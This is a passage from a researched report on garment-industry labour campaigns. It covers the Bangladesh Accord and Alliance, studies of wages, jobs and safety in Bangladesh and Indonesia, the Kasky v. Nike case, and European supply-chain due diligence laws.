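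The Accord wanted employers to pay the full amount, which was four months' wages if the factory closed for good. Of eight such factories, one had paid in full by the time of the study and three had paid two or three months' wages. The other four cases were unresolved, and in one, negotiations had lasted over a year. Some unionists whose organisations had signed the Accord told Donaghey and Reinecke that they preferred the Alliance's speed.

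The Accord did not want owners to leave the brands to pay their debts, and negotiating gave unions practice in bargaining. These aims were reasonable but did little to help workers with rent due the next month. Either programme could have paid workers first and then tried to recover the money from the owners.

The two complaint systems also served different purposes. The Alliance's helpline received 98,580 calls between July 2014 and October 2016. About a fifth of the issues concerned safety, including fires, locked exits and cracked columns. Staff reported problems to factory managers, and the Alliance's own experts became involved if the danger was serious. Workers could use the helpline easily, even in the great majority of factories that had no union.

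The Accord had received only 67 complaints by October 2016, though the total passed 900 by 2018. Its system was slower, but it could order a remedy. At the Dress and Dismatic factory in Dhaka, managers forced nine workers to resign after union members reported that the building was overloaded. After a six-month investigation, the Accord ordered the factory to rehire them with back pay or stop supplying Accord brands. The factory complied in December 2015.

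A similar order failed at BEO Apparel, a supplier to the discount chain Lidl. The union there had complained about a boiler explosion, and managers later dismissed 48 workers who had attended a meeting called by the Accord. The Accord ordered their reinstatement, and the factory refused. In February 2015 Accord negotiators saw attackers beat the union's general secretary and other employees with sticks and iron bars. The threat of losing customers did not protect the workers, because the owner closed the factory 15 days later instead of complying. The dismissed union members received back pay, but about 1,000 people lost their jobs.

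### The arbitration cases and the cost of repairs

In 2016 IndustriALL and UNI used the Accord's arbitration clause to bring claims against two global brands at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague. They argued that the brands had failed to deal with hazards that inspectors had found at their suppliers.

Both brands settled, one in December 2017 and the other in January 2018. The second brand agreed to pay $2 million for repairs at its suppliers and $300,000 to a union fund for supply-chain workers. The brands' names and the amount of the first settlement are secret.

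These cases are the clearest evidence that the Accord's legal force mattered. Under an ordinary code, the unions could have criticised the brands publicly but not brought a claim against them. Other brands may have paid for repairs to avoid similar claims, although there is no way to count them. The secrecy limited the effect, because other brands could not learn exactly what conduct had led to a claim, and customers could not learn which brands were responsible.

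Most factories seem to have paid for their own repairs. Researchers working on the same project as Kabeer and colleagues interviewed 109 managers at Accord and Alliance suppliers, and none had received help with the cost. Larger factories generally used profits or loans, while small and medium ones struggled and many went out of business. The brands paid for inspections, but Anner's price data show that they were also paying less for many of the clothes.

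The Accord's wording helps explain this. Brands had to negotiate terms that made it "financially feasible" for factories to be safe, which could mean a loan, a higher price or enough orders. The factories had not signed the agreement, so their managers depended on the unions to enforce a clause that partly benefited the factories. Unions had little reason to spend money on a case on an employer's behalf unless workers were still in danger.

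### Boudreau's experiment with safety committees

Boudreau's experiment provides much stronger causal evidence than the repair totals, though on a narrower question. In 2013 Bangladesh began requiring factories with 50 or more workers to have a safety committee with equal numbers of workers and managers. Factory owners resisted, and the government took more than two years to publish the detailed rules, which it then enforced weakly. The Alliance decided to enforce the law on its suppliers in stages, and Boudreau randomly chose which factories would go first.

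The experiment ran in 2017 and 2018 and covered 84 factories with nearly 92,000 workers. The Alliance enforced the law immediately at 41 of them, while the other 43 waited. The Alliance trained two workers and two managers from each committee for two days. Each committee then drew up a plan for its legal duties, and the Alliance monitored its progress for six months through emails, calls and visits. A factory that repeatedly failed to send evidence risked suspension by all 29 brands.

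Researchers visited each factory at the start, after about five months, and after nine or ten months. They surveyed randomly chosen workers, checked documents and, on the later visits, inspected the production floor. Four factories dropped out. The table compares the remaining factories in the two groups. The first three results are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary.

| Outcome | After about 5 months | After 9 or 10 months |
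|---|---|---|
| Compliance with the committee law | 0.22 higher | 0.21 to 0.22 higher |
| Safety | 0.14 to 0.16 higher | 0.08 higher, not significant |
| Job satisfaction and well-being | 0.14 to 0.15 lower, weak evidence | 0.07 to 0.11 higher, not significant |
| Total wages paid | No significant change | No significant change |
| Number of employees | No significant change | No significant change |

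The committees mainly became more active. By the second visit, 56% of the committees under enforcement had carried out a risk assessment, compared with 15% of the others. Workers were more likely to wear protective equipment and to use machines with proper guards. Records from 62 factories suggest that about 15% fewer workers visited the factory clinic each day. Recorded injuries rose slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant. Boudreau expected that stronger committees might encourage workers to report more injuries, so the rise does not necessarily mean the factories became more dangerous.

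The committees did not speed up building repairs, since they can get workers to wear gloves much more easily than they can get an owner to pay for new columns.

Boudreau found no loss of pay or jobs, but the experiment was too small to rule one out. Her short-run estimates are compatible with a fall of up to about 7% in total wages or 5% in employment, as well as small increases. Output per hour probably did not fall by more than about 3%.

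Most of the benefit came in better-managed factories, which Boudreau identified by how often managers held production meetings with workers. Compliance there rose by 0.36 standard deviations in the short run, compared with 0.08 in the others. The safety gain also looked larger (0.23 against 0.06), but that difference could be due to chance. Job satisfaction fell at first in the badly managed factories, perhaps because workers saw a new committee and then found that managers did not listen to it. Boudreau could not test this explanation.

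Some factories also misled the Alliance. In 13 of the 36 factories that had entered the programme by the second visit, the committee had not carried out a risk assessment, although the Alliance's records indicated that it had. In a few cases managers had done the assessment themselves, and in a couple the researchers concluded that the factory had falsified the record. Close monitoring therefore had the same weakness as ordinary audits when it relied on documents.

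The Alliance helped fund the research but had no right to review or block the paper. The results show that brands can improve compliance with a local law without a binding agreement with unions. Every factory in the experiment was already an Alliance supplier, so the results do not show that the Alliance was as good as the Accord. They also do not show how long the improvement in safety lasts once close monitoring ends.

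### What workers said

Kabeer and colleagues surveyed 1,500 workers from 240 factories around Dhaka in 2017, interviewing them at home, away from managers. About 85% said building safety had improved at their factory since Rana Plaza, and 90% said they could refuse to enter a building they thought unsafe, though women were less sure of this than men.

Other conditions had improved less. About 40% said overtime had got worse, and 83% said it was compulsory. Around three-quarters had been mistreated, most often through verbal abuse. Only 4% said their factory had a union. 85% had received safety training, but 6% had received training on their rights and collective bargaining.

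Workers at factories in either programme were more likely to report safety improvements than workers elsewhere, even after the researchers allowed for factory size. The programmes may not have caused this difference, because the brands that joined could have been using better factories from the start. The survey also cannot separate the effects of the Accord from those of the Alliance, because only 1.5% of the workers were in factories covered by the Alliance alone. Just over half were in factories covered by both, and 29% were in factories covered by the Accord alone.

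Workers who rated their participation committee, which represents both workers and managers, as effective reported more improvement on everything the survey asked about, including overtime. Like Boudreau's results, this suggests that committees work best where managers respond to them. But workers who are happy with their factory may rate its committee highly for that reason, so the survey cannot show how much the committee itself achieved.

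### Which companies joined

The Accord and the Alliance did not bind companies that had not joined, and few US importers of clothing from Bangladesh had. Ahlquist and Mosley used US customs records from parts of 2011 to 2015 to identify 1,356 companies that received clothing from Bangladesh. Only 24 belonged to the Accord and 29 to the Alliance, directly or through a parent company, and Fruit of the Loom belonged to both. Together, these members made up less than 4% of the importers.

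The members were large, so their share of the goods was much greater than 4%, but still a minority of the shipments the researchers could trace. Some importers hide their names in customs records, so the true share may be higher. The two programmes also covered more of the industry than these American figures suggest. Boudreau estimates that they oversaw 60% to 70% of it, with the government responsible for the rest.

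Retailers and companies with well-known brands were more likely to join, as were companies listed on a stock exchange and those that bought more from Bangladesh. American companies were less likely than foreign ones to join the Accord, but no less likely to join the Alliance. These patterns are consistent with companies joining to protect their reputations and American companies worrying about lawsuits. They also mean that campaigns had the least effect on wholesalers and other companies unknown to shoppers. A factory that sells only to such companies has little to fear from a brand boycott or a joint ban.

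### Sovereignty and scope

The main political objection to the Accord was that foreign companies and unions were regulating Bangladeshi factories without the owners' agreement. Kabeer and colleagues describe a wider complaint from suppliers that such programmes are a form of imperialism, because foreigners set the rules and local businesses pay for them.

The complaint about money is justified, given the 109 managers who received no help. The Accord's position is stronger on the rules, because its inspections used Bangladesh's own building code and a government official kept the final power to close a factory. Workers also shared the concern with safety, and more than 65% of those surveyed called a safe and healthy workplace "very important". Only 2% felt that way about joining a union and bargaining collectively, but many of them had never worked in a unionised factory, so the low figure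 may reflect their experience more than what they would choose.

Private inspectors may also relieve the government of pressure to inspect factories itself. The Accord was supposed to be temporary for that reason, but handing over to a weak inspectorate could have undone its work. In May 2018, Bangladesh's High Court ordered the Accord to stop operating by November. The Supreme Court suspended the order, and the government maintained that its own regulators were ready to take over.

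Critics also objected that the programmes covered little beyond fire and building safety. The programmes did not set wages or limit overtime, and their inspections even left out boilers. But a narrow agreement was easier to negotiate, and compliance with it was easier to inspect. The Accord's rule against retaliation did apply to some union disputes, as at Dress and Dismatic. It helped workers who had complained about safety, but not those who had lost their jobs for demanding higher pay.

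### The programmes' successors

A new version of the Accord took effect on 1 June 2018, and 192 companies had signed it by March 2019. The Accord reached a settlement with the manufacturers' association in 2019, and in June 2020 it handed its inspections in Bangladesh to a local body, the RMG Sustainability Council. Manufacturers, brands and unions are equally represented on the council's board. This addressed the factory owners' complaint about being shut out, but it also gave the companies under inspection a say in how inspections work.

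The brands and unions kept a separate binding contract. The International Accord replaced the earlier agreement in September 2021, and its signatories renewed it in November 2023 for three years, to be followed by another three. They also extended the model to Pakistan from January 2023, a decade after the Ali Enterprises fire. The Pakistani programme also relies on inspections, repairs and a complaints system, and brands are answerable to unions if they break their promises.

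Of the Alliance's 29 companies, 22 joined Nirapon, another voluntary programme. Nirapon took over some of the monitoring and training in 2019 and was still operating in mid-2023. Several companies also joined the Life and Building Safety Initiative, which works in Cambodia, India and Vietnam.

### Lesotho and Dindigul

Other enforceable agreements have dealt with sexual violence, which ordinary audits rarely detect. In Lesotho, the Worker Rights Consortium found that managers at jeans factories owned by the Taiwanese company Nien Hsing were pressing women to have sex with them to keep their jobs. In 2019 Levi Strauss, The Children's Place and Kontoor Brands, which owns Wrangler, signed agreements with local unions and women's groups. An independent organisation investigates complaints, and the brands must reduce their orders if Nien Hsing does not carry out the remedies.

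The Dindigul Agreement in southern India followed the killing of Jeyasre Kathiravel, a young garment worker, in January 2021. Her supervisor was charged with her murder. In 2022 her union, led by Dalit women, signed the agreement with her employer, Eastman Exports. H&M, Gap and PVH made binding commitments to support it. Workers trained by the union monitor the shop floor and help colleagues report harassment.

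In both places the manufacturer signed too, which gave it clear duties and avoided the Accord's dispute over excluding owners. But each agreement covers only one company's factories, and brands signed only after a scandal had made the abuse hard to ignore. Likewise, the Accord's 2012 draft could not attract four companies until more than 1,100 people had died.

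## Did campaigns raise wages or cost jobs?

Higher pay and safer buildings make a garment worker more expensive to employ, so a campaign that wins them may also reduce the number of jobs. Economists have tested this mainly in Indonesia, where campaigners targeted Nike's shoe suppliers in the 1990s, and in Bangladesh after Rana Plaza collapsed.

### The economists' dispute

Critics of the campaigns argue that a sewing job that looks terrible to an American shopper may pay more than farm work or street selling, which is why people take it. If campaigns make these jobs more expensive, the factory may hire fewer people or the brand may move its orders, and some workers will have to fall back on something worse. The economist Jagdish Bhagwati has made this argument about living-wage campaigns, and the columnist Nicholas Kristof has argued that poor countries need more sweatshops. Benjamin Powell,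 an economist at Texas Tech University, applies the argument to safety. Writing for the Independent Institute, an American think tank, he argues that buyers will shift work to other countries unless safer buildings raise workers' productivity in proportion to what the buildings cost.

This argument assumes that factories compete for workers and already pay them roughly what they are worth to the business. But if workers have few other places to go, an employer can hold wages down, which economists call monopsony. Suppose a factory employs ten people at $2 a day and would have to offer $2.20 to attract an eleventh. If it pays everyone the same, hiring the eleventh adds $4.20 a day to its wage bill, because it pays the new worker $2.20 and gives the other ten a raise of 20 cents each. It will not hire someone who adds only $4 a day to its income. If a law or a campaign forces it to pay everyone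 $2.20 anyway, the eleventh worker adds only $2.20 to the wage bill and is worth hiring. A forced raise can therefore increase both pay and jobs, as long as the new wage stays below what an extra worker adds. In the 1990s David Card and Alan Krueger used monopsony as one explanation of why a higher minimum wage need not reduce employment, and other economists have disputed their evidence ever since.

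Brands could also absorb the cost. Harrison and Scorse cite a 1998 Nike figure that labour in developing countries made up about 4% of the cost of a $90 shoe, or $3.60. A 25% raise would add 90 cents. But the factory pays the wages, and the brand may refuse to raise the price it pays the factory, as most buyers in Bangladesh did after the 2013 wage increase.

### Two kinds of pressure on Indonesia

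Indonesia's factories came under pressure from the US government as well as from campaigners. The United States lets poor countries export some goods to it at low or zero tariffs. Between 1987 and 1995, American groups filed seven petitions to take this privilege away from Indonesia, according to *Improving the Conditions of Workers?* (Harrison and Scorse, 2005). The petitions concerned violations such as restrictions on unions and strikes, and did not mention wages. The Indonesian government eased some of the restrictions but mainly responded by raising the minimum wage, which roughly doubled after inflation. The privilege did not cover shoes or much of the clothing trade, but Indonesia had a lot to lose because nearly a quarter of its exports to the United States benefited from it.

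Ann Harrison and Jason Scorse therefore had to separate the effect of the campaigns from that of the minimum wage. They used a compulsory government survey of manufacturers with more than 20 employees, which covered about 13,000 firms in 1990. They compared 1990 with 1996 and left out later years because the 1997 financial crisis disrupted wages and jobs throughout the country.

The definition of a targeted plant varied across the three published versions of the study. In the 2004 draft, it was a plant that made textiles, clothing or shoes and either exported or had foreign owners. The 2005 article also required the plant to be in a district where suppliers to brands such as Nike, Reebok and Adidas had drawn media attention. Some plants that met all three conditions may never have made anything for those brands, which would tend to make the campaigns' effect look smaller than it was.

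The new minimum wage applied to every manufacturer, whereas the campaigns concentrated on a few industries. Simplified, the calculation in the 2004 draft was:

wage growth = a + b × (minimum-wage gap) + c × (targeted plant) + other plant characteristics

The gap is the difference between what a plant paid in 1990 and the legal minimum in 1996, so b measures the effect of the law. The extra growth at targeted plants, c, is the estimated effect of the campaigns. The economists estimated b at about 0.52, and the average gap was 50%, so the law raised unskilled workers' real pay by about 25%.

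The average wages from the 2005 article show why the adjustment matters. They are yearly wages of production workers in 1996 dollars.

| Type of plant | 1990 | 1996 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exporters of textiles, clothing and shoes | $623 | $886 | +42% |
| Exporters in other industries | $824 | $905 | +10% |
| Foreign-owned, textiles, clothing and shoes | $756 | $967 | +28% |
| Foreign-owned, other industries | $1,517 | $1,618 | +7% |
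| Domestic, textiles, clothing and shoes | $459 | $613 | +34% |
| Domestic, other industries | $483 | $661 | +37% |

Clothing and shoe exporters raised wages by 42%, far more than other exporters did. But domestic plants, which no campaign had targeted, raised theirs by about a third because they had been paying so little that the new minimum wage forced large increases. Some of the exporters' increase must have the same cause.

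After adjusting for this, Harrison and Scorse estimated in 2005 that real wages at targeted plants grew by an additional 20% to 25% over the six years, compared with other foreign-owned or exporting plants in the same industries. Their estimate in the 2004 draft, which used a looser definition, was 10% to 20%. The final version, *Multinationals and Anti-sweatshop Activism* (Harrison and Scorse, 2010), also found "large real wage increases for targeted enterprises".

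The 2004 draft found no extra gain for skilled workers. This is evidence against the explanation that a boom in shoe exports raised wages without any campaign, because a boom would probably have benefited skilled workers too. The plants did not offset the raises by cutting other benefits. Plants with 25 or fewer workers showed no gain, as one would expect if campaigners and reporters focused mainly on large factories.

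Harrison and Scorse also found in the draft that all the extra wage growth at clothing and shoe exporters came from better compliance with the minimum wage. The fine for underpaying was only about $50, so the law alone gave a large factory little reason to comply, but bad publicity could cost it far more. The campaigns seem to have worked by getting factories to pay a wage that the government had set but barely enforced. If the minimum had not been rising, they might have achieved much less.

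### Closures and jobs in Indonesia

The 2010 article found that the campaigns had no significant effect on employment, but it did find lower investment, lower profits and a higher probability of closure at smaller plants. The lower profits suggest that factories did not pass the full cost of the raises on to the brands.

The finding on closures is less certain than the one on wages. In the 2004 draft, the extra closures were among exporters with at least 100 workers, not smaller plants. About 10% of all plants dropped out of the survey each year, compared with roughly 20% of large clothing and shoe exporters. But plants that had raised wages faster were no more likely to close. Some plants may have closed because production was moving to cheaper countries anyway.

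The plants that stayed open grew quickly enough to offset the closures. The average clothing or shoe exporter had 404 production workers in 1990 and 766 in 1996, while the average exporter in other industries shrank from 400 to 297. Demand helped, because Nike's share of the world shoe market rose by almost half during the 1990s, which gave its suppliers orders to fill even as their wage bills went up.

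The minimum wage, by contrast, seems to have reduced employment. Harrison and Scorse put the loss at up to 10 percentage points of unskilled employment across manufacturing. *Do anti-sweatshop campaigns reduce employment?* (Blattman 2010) presented Harrison and Scorse's final article as evidence against job losses, and a reader replied by quoting this finding from the article's last page. An earlier study put the loss at only 2%, and another, which compared factories on either side of the border between Jakarta and West Java, found no loss at large clothing, textile, leather and shoe firms. Large exporters in these industries may have been better able to afford a raise than other Indonesian manufacturers.

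Makioka (2021), in *The impact of anti‐sweatshop activism on employment*, disputes the earlier finding that the campaigns themselves had not reduced employment. He found that they did so at multinational companies in Indonesia, and he attributes the earlier result to differences between the targeted plants and the plants used for comparison. Such differences could be large. In 1990, foreign-owned clothing and shoe plants had an average of 738 production workers, while foreign-owned plants in other industries had 289. Plants that differ so much in size probably would not have grown at the same rate without a campaign.

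Both results can be consistent with the growth in jobs. If a plant would have grown from 700 workers to 1,300 but grew only to 1,100, it has 200 fewer jobs than it would have had, even though it dismissed no one. Makioka's criticism is a reason to doubt that the campaigns had no effect on jobs. It matters less for the wage result, which is also supported by comparisons within the clothing and shoe industries and by a separate check of skilled workers' pay.

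Foreign campaigns did little for Indonesians whose employers did not supply a well-known brand. *The Outcome of NGOs Activism on Domestic Firms in Developing Countries* (Fontagné and Limardi, 2013), a conference draft, examines what happened after Indonesia legalised independent unions in 2000. Unskilled wages in small domestic firms rose more in districts where local labour NGOs were active than elsewhere in the same provinces. The NGOs gave the inexperienced unions legal advice and taught workers their rights. They were based in big cities such as Jakarta and Surabaya, where wages might have risen faster anyway, although the two groups of districts had followed similar trends before 1997. The result suggests that local groups can raise pay where a brand's reputation is not at stake, if workers can legally organise.

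### How many jobs Bangladesh lost

The largest estimate of job losses is for Bangladesh. In *Anti-sweatshop activism and the safety-employment tradeoff*, Grier, Mahmood and Powell (2023) estimated that the response to Rana Plaza left the country with 33.3% fewer garment factories by 2016 and 28.3% fewer garment workers by 2017 than it would otherwise have had. They used synthetic control, a method that compares the affected place with a weighted average of unaffected places whose history closely matched its own before the event.

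The second figure is an estimate that garment employment was 28.3% lower than it would otherwise have been, which doesn't mean that 28.3% of garment workers lost their jobs. The industry employed about 4 million people. If that was the number in 2017, the estimate implies that it would otherwise have been about 5.6 million. To reach that from 4 million in 2013, the industry would have had to grow by nearly 9% a year. That is possible for an industry that had grown rapidly since the 1980s, but nobody can directly observe the 1.6 million jobs that make up the difference.

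*The Effects of International Scrutiny on Manufacturing Workers*, a draft study by Bossavie, Cho and Heath (2020), shows a short dip in garment employment that had disappeared by 2015. The number of factories registered with the manufacturers' association also fell. The researchers suggest that work moved from small subcontractors to larger factories. Some factories were also closed deliberately because they were dangerous.

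The choice of comparison countries could exaggerate the loss. According to *Bangladesh's garment workers and the problem of unintended consequences*, published by the IEA, a British free-market think tank, the comparison was with Bangladesh's near neighbours, and brands had moved orders to other countries. If some of those orders went to the comparison countries, they would count twice, once as a loss in Bangladesh and again as growth that Bangladesh supposedly should have matched. Workers elsewhere would also have gained some of the jobs that Bangladeshis lost.

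Trade figures do not show buyers leaving Bangladesh in large numbers. The country's share of world clothing exports rose from 4.2% in 2010 to 6.4% in 2018. That share might have risen further without the reforms, but a country losing its customers would not normally increase its share.

A synthetic control also attributes everything unusual that happened in Bangladesh after 2013 to the disaster response. This includes the 77% increase in the garment industry's minimum wage that December, which followed protests by Bangladeshi workers. It would also include unrelated changes, such as factories buying labour-saving machines sooner than their neighbours did. The 28.3% is therefore weak evidence about the effect of safety inspections alone. Boudreau's experiment found no significant loss of jobs from stronger safety committees, but a committee costs much less than new columns and fire doors.

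Grier and his co-authors may still be right that the response reduced employment. Their theory is reasonable, factories paid for most of their own repairs, and many small ones closed. The main doubt is how many jobs were lost. *The Rana Plaza Disaster and Its Aftermath*, a chapter in Powell's (2025) book on sweatshops, repeats both figures, so it adds no independent evidence.

### What happened to pay and conditions in Bangladesh

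Safety improvements could also have lowered workers' pay. In a competitive market, a dangerous job has to pay more than a safe one to attract workers, so an employer that makes the job safer can cut the wage.

Bossavie, Cho and Heath (2023) found no such cut in *The effects of international scrutiny on manufacturing workers*, the published version of the 2020 draft. They found that the responses to Rana Plaza raised wages by about 10% and improved working conditions by 0.80 standard deviations. If conditions followed a bell curve, an improvement of that size would move an average worker ahead of about 79% of the others. The measure of conditions combines items such as sick leave, maternity leave, injuries, danger and harassment, according to Nagashima's (2024) review of the article, *Does international scrutiny improve workplace safety in the manufacturing sector?*

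The researchers used Bangladesh's national labour force surveys from 2003 to 2016. They took the change in garment workers' pay after 2013 in the four districts with most of the export factories, and subtracted the change for other workers in those districts. They then calculated the same difference for the rest of the country and subtracted that too. This removes the effects of shocks that hit every industry in the export districts or hit garment workers equally everywhere. A shock that affected only garment workers in the export districts, such as a change in foreign demand, could still distort the result. The researchers examined several such shocks, including changes in other exporting countries' market shares, and judged them unlikely to explain the result.

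The 2020 draft, by contrast, found that women's wages rose at first but were an estimated 20% lower three years after the disaster, and that women had become less likely to have a written contract. It used a synthetic control built from other Bangladeshi industries, which for women were mostly food and drink manufacturing and mineral products such as glass and cement. But women's wages in those industries had not closely tracked garment wages even before 2013. The published design makes better use of the fact that foreign buyers were concentrated in a few districts, so its result should replace the draft's. Still, the change from a large loss for women to a general gain shows how much these estimates depend on the comparison group.

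Nagashima argues that wages could rise along with safety because garment employers had monopsony power and had been underpaying workers. The higher minimum wage is another possible reason, but its direct effect may have been small. According to an estimate in the 2020 draft, fewer than 5% of garment workers had been earning less than the new minimum, not counting overtime. Factories may also have raised pay above the minimum to keep experienced workers.

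These surveys avoid one weakness of audits, because the interviewers worked for the government. But the surveys asked about injuries, danger and abuse only from 2013, so they provide very little information on those items before the disaster. The improvement in sick leave is easier to establish because every survey asked about it.

### Effects on workers elsewhere in the economy

Most of these studies cover only the industry under pressure, but workers who cannot get a job there will look elsewhere and may push down wages in other industries. In their 2022 working paper *Responsible Sourcing?*, Alonso Alfaro-Ureña and colleagues tried to measure such effects in Costa Rica, where multinational companies had introduced labour and other standards for their local suppliers. After a multinational introduced standards, its suppliers' sales and employment fell, while the pay of workers who had started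 on low wages rose.

The researchers then used a model to estimate the effect on the whole economy. In the model, low-paid workers already employed by affected suppliers, roughly one-third of all low-paid workers, gained. Most other low-paid workers lost because their wages fell and prices rose. These results depend on assumptions about how workers and firms respond, so they are less certain than the measured changes at suppliers. The study also covers many industries in a richer country than Bangladesh. But it suggests losses that comparing targeted factories with others cannot detect, since workers at the other factories may be the ones who lose.

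### Weighing raises against lost jobs

Even if the estimates for Bangladesh were exactly right, they would not show whether workers gained overall. Under the most pessimistic estimate of job losses, about 72 of every 100 garment jobs would remain. If those jobs would have paid $100 a month without the reforms, the published wage estimate implies that each would pay $10 more, a total gain of $720 a month for the workers who keep them.

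The loss depends on what the other 28 people do instead. Before Rana Plaza, women in garment factories earned about 24% more than similar women in the comparison industries, according to the 2020 draft. If all 28 found other jobs at that lower rate, about $81 a month, they would lose a total of roughly $540 a month. The group as a whole would still earn slightly more than before and would have safer workplaces. If none of them found paid work, they would lose $2,800 a month, and the reforms would have cost workers far more pay than they gained.

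Powell and the campaigners differ most on this point, and the wage and employment studies do not resolve it. A young woman who stays in her village because no factory is hiring does not appear in surveys as a displaced garment worker. The evidence from Indonesia is more favourable to campaigners, because the wage gain there was larger and even Makioka's finding concerns only multinationals. A campaign is less likely to lead to job losses when demand is growing and labour is a small part of the price, as with Nike's shoes in the 1990s. The same raise puts jobs at much greater risk in a factory that makes cheap clothes on a thin margin.

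### How wages can rise while audit grades stay flat

Timing partly explains why the Indonesian study shows a wage gain of 20% or more while most Nike suppliers' compliance grades did not improve between their first rating and their latest. The study ended in 1996, and Nike's ratings covered 1998 to 2005, so the factories in Indonesia had already given these raises when Nike began grading its suppliers.

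Grades also measure compliance with rules, which can change. In 1990 almost 90% of foreign-owned plants in Indonesia paid average wages at or above the legal minimum, but by 1995 only about 70% did. Real wages at these plants rose overall during the period, but the minimum rose faster. An auditor who checked pay against the law would have recorded more violations in 1995, even though many workers were earning more.

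A single grade combines pay with hours, safety and other conditions, so a factory can raise wages and still get a C for excessive overtime. A factory that already pays the minimum gets no better grade for paying 20% above it. To find out whether pay has risen, a brand has to compare what the same factories paid in different years, after adjusting for inflation and overtime.

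## When a company's promise becomes a legal duty

A brand that breaks its own supplier code usually faces no penalty in court. The Bangladesh Accord allowed unions to take brands to private arbitration, but only over building safety in Bangladesh. Consumer law can also penalise a company for describing its factories falsely, and newer laws require large companies to look for abuses among their suppliers, whether or not they have promised to.

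### Kasky v. Nike

Marc Kasky, a Californian activist, sued Nike in 1998. He didn't claim to have lost money himself, because state law at the time allowed anyone to sue on behalf of the public over misleading advertising.

*Kasky v. Nike, Inc.*, a 2002 California Supreme Court decision, describes a complaint about claims Nike had made in press releases, letters to newspapers and a letter to university presidents and athletics directors. Nike had written that its factories protected workers from physical and sexual abuse, paid double the local minimum wage on average, and provided free meals and health care. It had also claimed that workers received a "living wage". The plaintiff, Kasky, wanted Nike to give up any money it had earned through false statements and to pay for a court-approved campaign correcting them.

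Nike replied that the US Constitution protected its statements as free speech. American courts give commercial speech, such as advertising, less protection than political speech, and a state may ban commercial speech that is false or misleading. Two lower courts decided that Nike had been taking part in a public debate and dismissed the case.

On 2 May 2002 the California Supreme Court reversed the lower courts by four votes to three. The majority reasoned that Nike's statements were commercial because the company was speaking to its customers, about its own business, in order to sell its products. The court did not decide whether Nike had lied. There had been no trial, so the judges had to assume for the moment that Kasky's allegations were true.

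The ruling alarmed business lawyers. FindLaw's *California's "Creeping Commercial Speech"* objected that someone who had suffered no harm could now suppress a company's side of a public controversy. Nike's critics faced no such risk if they exaggerated. The majority answered that Nike could defend its labour practices as vigorously as it liked, but that "it must speak truthfully" about its own operations. This answer is good for a claim like paying double the minimum wage, which Nike could have checked against payrolls. It is less convincing for "living wage", because the term had no agreed meaning.

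The US Supreme Court agreed to hear Nike's appeal in *Nike, Inc. v. Kasky*, which attracted some three dozen briefs, according to The New York Times. On 26 June 2003, the court dismissed the appeal in one sentence, without ruling on free speech. Justice Stevens thought it too early to decide new constitutional questions. Justice Breyer wanted to decide them, and warned that the Californian law "authorizes a purely ideological plaintiff" to take a political argument to court, as the trade publication SGB Online reported. Public Citizen, a consumer group, had urged the court to let the case go ahead so that the facts could come out.

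Nike settled the case in September 2003, so no judge or jury decided whether its statements were false. Under the settlement, it agreed to pay $1.5 million to the Fair Labor Association, of which it was a member, for monitoring and worker programmes.

### Three years without a report

Nike published its first corporate responsibility report in 2001, while it was winning the case, and stopped after the 2002 ruling. Murray (2005), in *Nike makes the step to transparency*, describes its April 2005 report as the end of "a three-year silence". During those years outsiders went without a source that had been fairly candid, at least by industry standards, about child labour in Pakistan and harassment in Indonesia.

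The law gave Nike a reason to say less because it penalised false statements but not silence. A cautious lawyer would cut an uncertain figure, but might also cut a true and embarrassing one that a plaintiff could quote. But Nike's silence lasted for a year and a half after the settlement, so legal risk may not have been the only cause. The 2005 report was also more useful than anything Nike had published before, because it came with the factory list.

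It is unclear whether the ruling made companies more honest. Courts still use it, and a Californian appeal court cited it in a 2025 case involving McDonald's, according to Go Syfert's *Kasky v. Nike, Inc*, an entry in a legal database. But in November 2004 California's voters restricted such lawsuits to people who had lost money or property, so Kasky could not bring the same case today. Nike still makes a similar claim about average pay, and reporters have disputed it again. Requiring companies to publish wages by country would address both false claims and the failure to disclose pay.

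### Three due diligence laws

Due diligence laws require a company to look for harm in its supply chain and act on what it finds. The company must make a serious effort, but it can comply even if abuses continue at a supplier. France passed the first general law of this kind in 2017, four years after Rana Plaza. Germany's took effect in 2023, and the EU adopted a directive in 2024, which member countries have to turn into national law. The table shows the EU rules as amended in 2026.

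| Law | Companies covered | What they must do | Who can enforce it | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | At least 5,000 employees in France, or 10,000 worldwide | Publish and carry out a "vigilance plan" | Anyone with a legitimate interest, including unions and NGOs | Court orders, daily payments for delay, damages |
| Germany | At least 1,000 employees in Germany | Analyse risks, take complaints, respond to violations | A federal agency | Fines of up to 2% of turnover for large companies, exclusion from public contracts |
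| EU | At least 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion turnover, or €1.5 billion turnover in the EU for foreign companies | Identify and address harm, take complaints, monitor, report | National authorities, and victims where national law allows | Fines of up to 3% of turnover |

The French law originally included fines of up to €10 million, but the Constitutional Council struck them down before the law took effect. German companies must routinely examine their direct suppliers, but they have to examine suppliers further down the chain only if they have specific reason to suspect a violation. That is a serious gap in the clothing trade because of its hidden subcontracting.

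The right to sue matters because a fine goes to the state rather than to the workers. After the Ali Enterprises fire, a survivor and three relatives of the dead sued KiK, the factory's main buyer, in Dortmund, Germany. The court applied Pakistani law and dismissed the case in 2019 because the time limit had passed. Germany's later law created no new right to damages, though it lets unions and NGOs bring existing claims on a worker's behalf.

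### How the EU directive shrank

The EU directive was meant to fill this gap. In its 2024 form, it covered European companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover. The largest would have had to comply from July 2027. Article 29(1) required every member country to let victims claim damages from companies that neglected their duties.

On 26 February 2025, seven months after the directive entered into force, the European Commission proposed cutting it back. The law firm Clifford Chance's briefing *Omnibus I the European Union concludes CSDDD and CSRD reforms* (2026) dates the political agreement to 9 December and the European Parliament's vote to a week later. According to ZDFheute's television investigation *Lieferkettengesetz unter Druck*, from Germany, the European People's Party, the main centre-right group, passed the changes with votes from right-wing and far-right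 groups.

The amended directive took effect on 18 March 2026. The European Commission now gives member countries until 26 July 2028 to pass national laws. Companies must comply a year after that, which is two years later than originally planned. The first reports will cover financial years starting in 2030. Nike would almost certainly still be covered, given the size of its European sales, but many medium-sized clothing brands will not be.

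The duties are lighter too. The European Parliament's *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements (Omnibus I)* (2026), an official summary, explains that a company first does a general survey of where harm is likely, "based solely on reasonably available information", and then looks closely only at the worst areas. If several areas look equally bad, it may put direct business partners first. For a clothing brand, the most readily available information is probably social audits. These rarely detect harassment or union-busting, so a brand could comply with the law and still examine the wrong areas.

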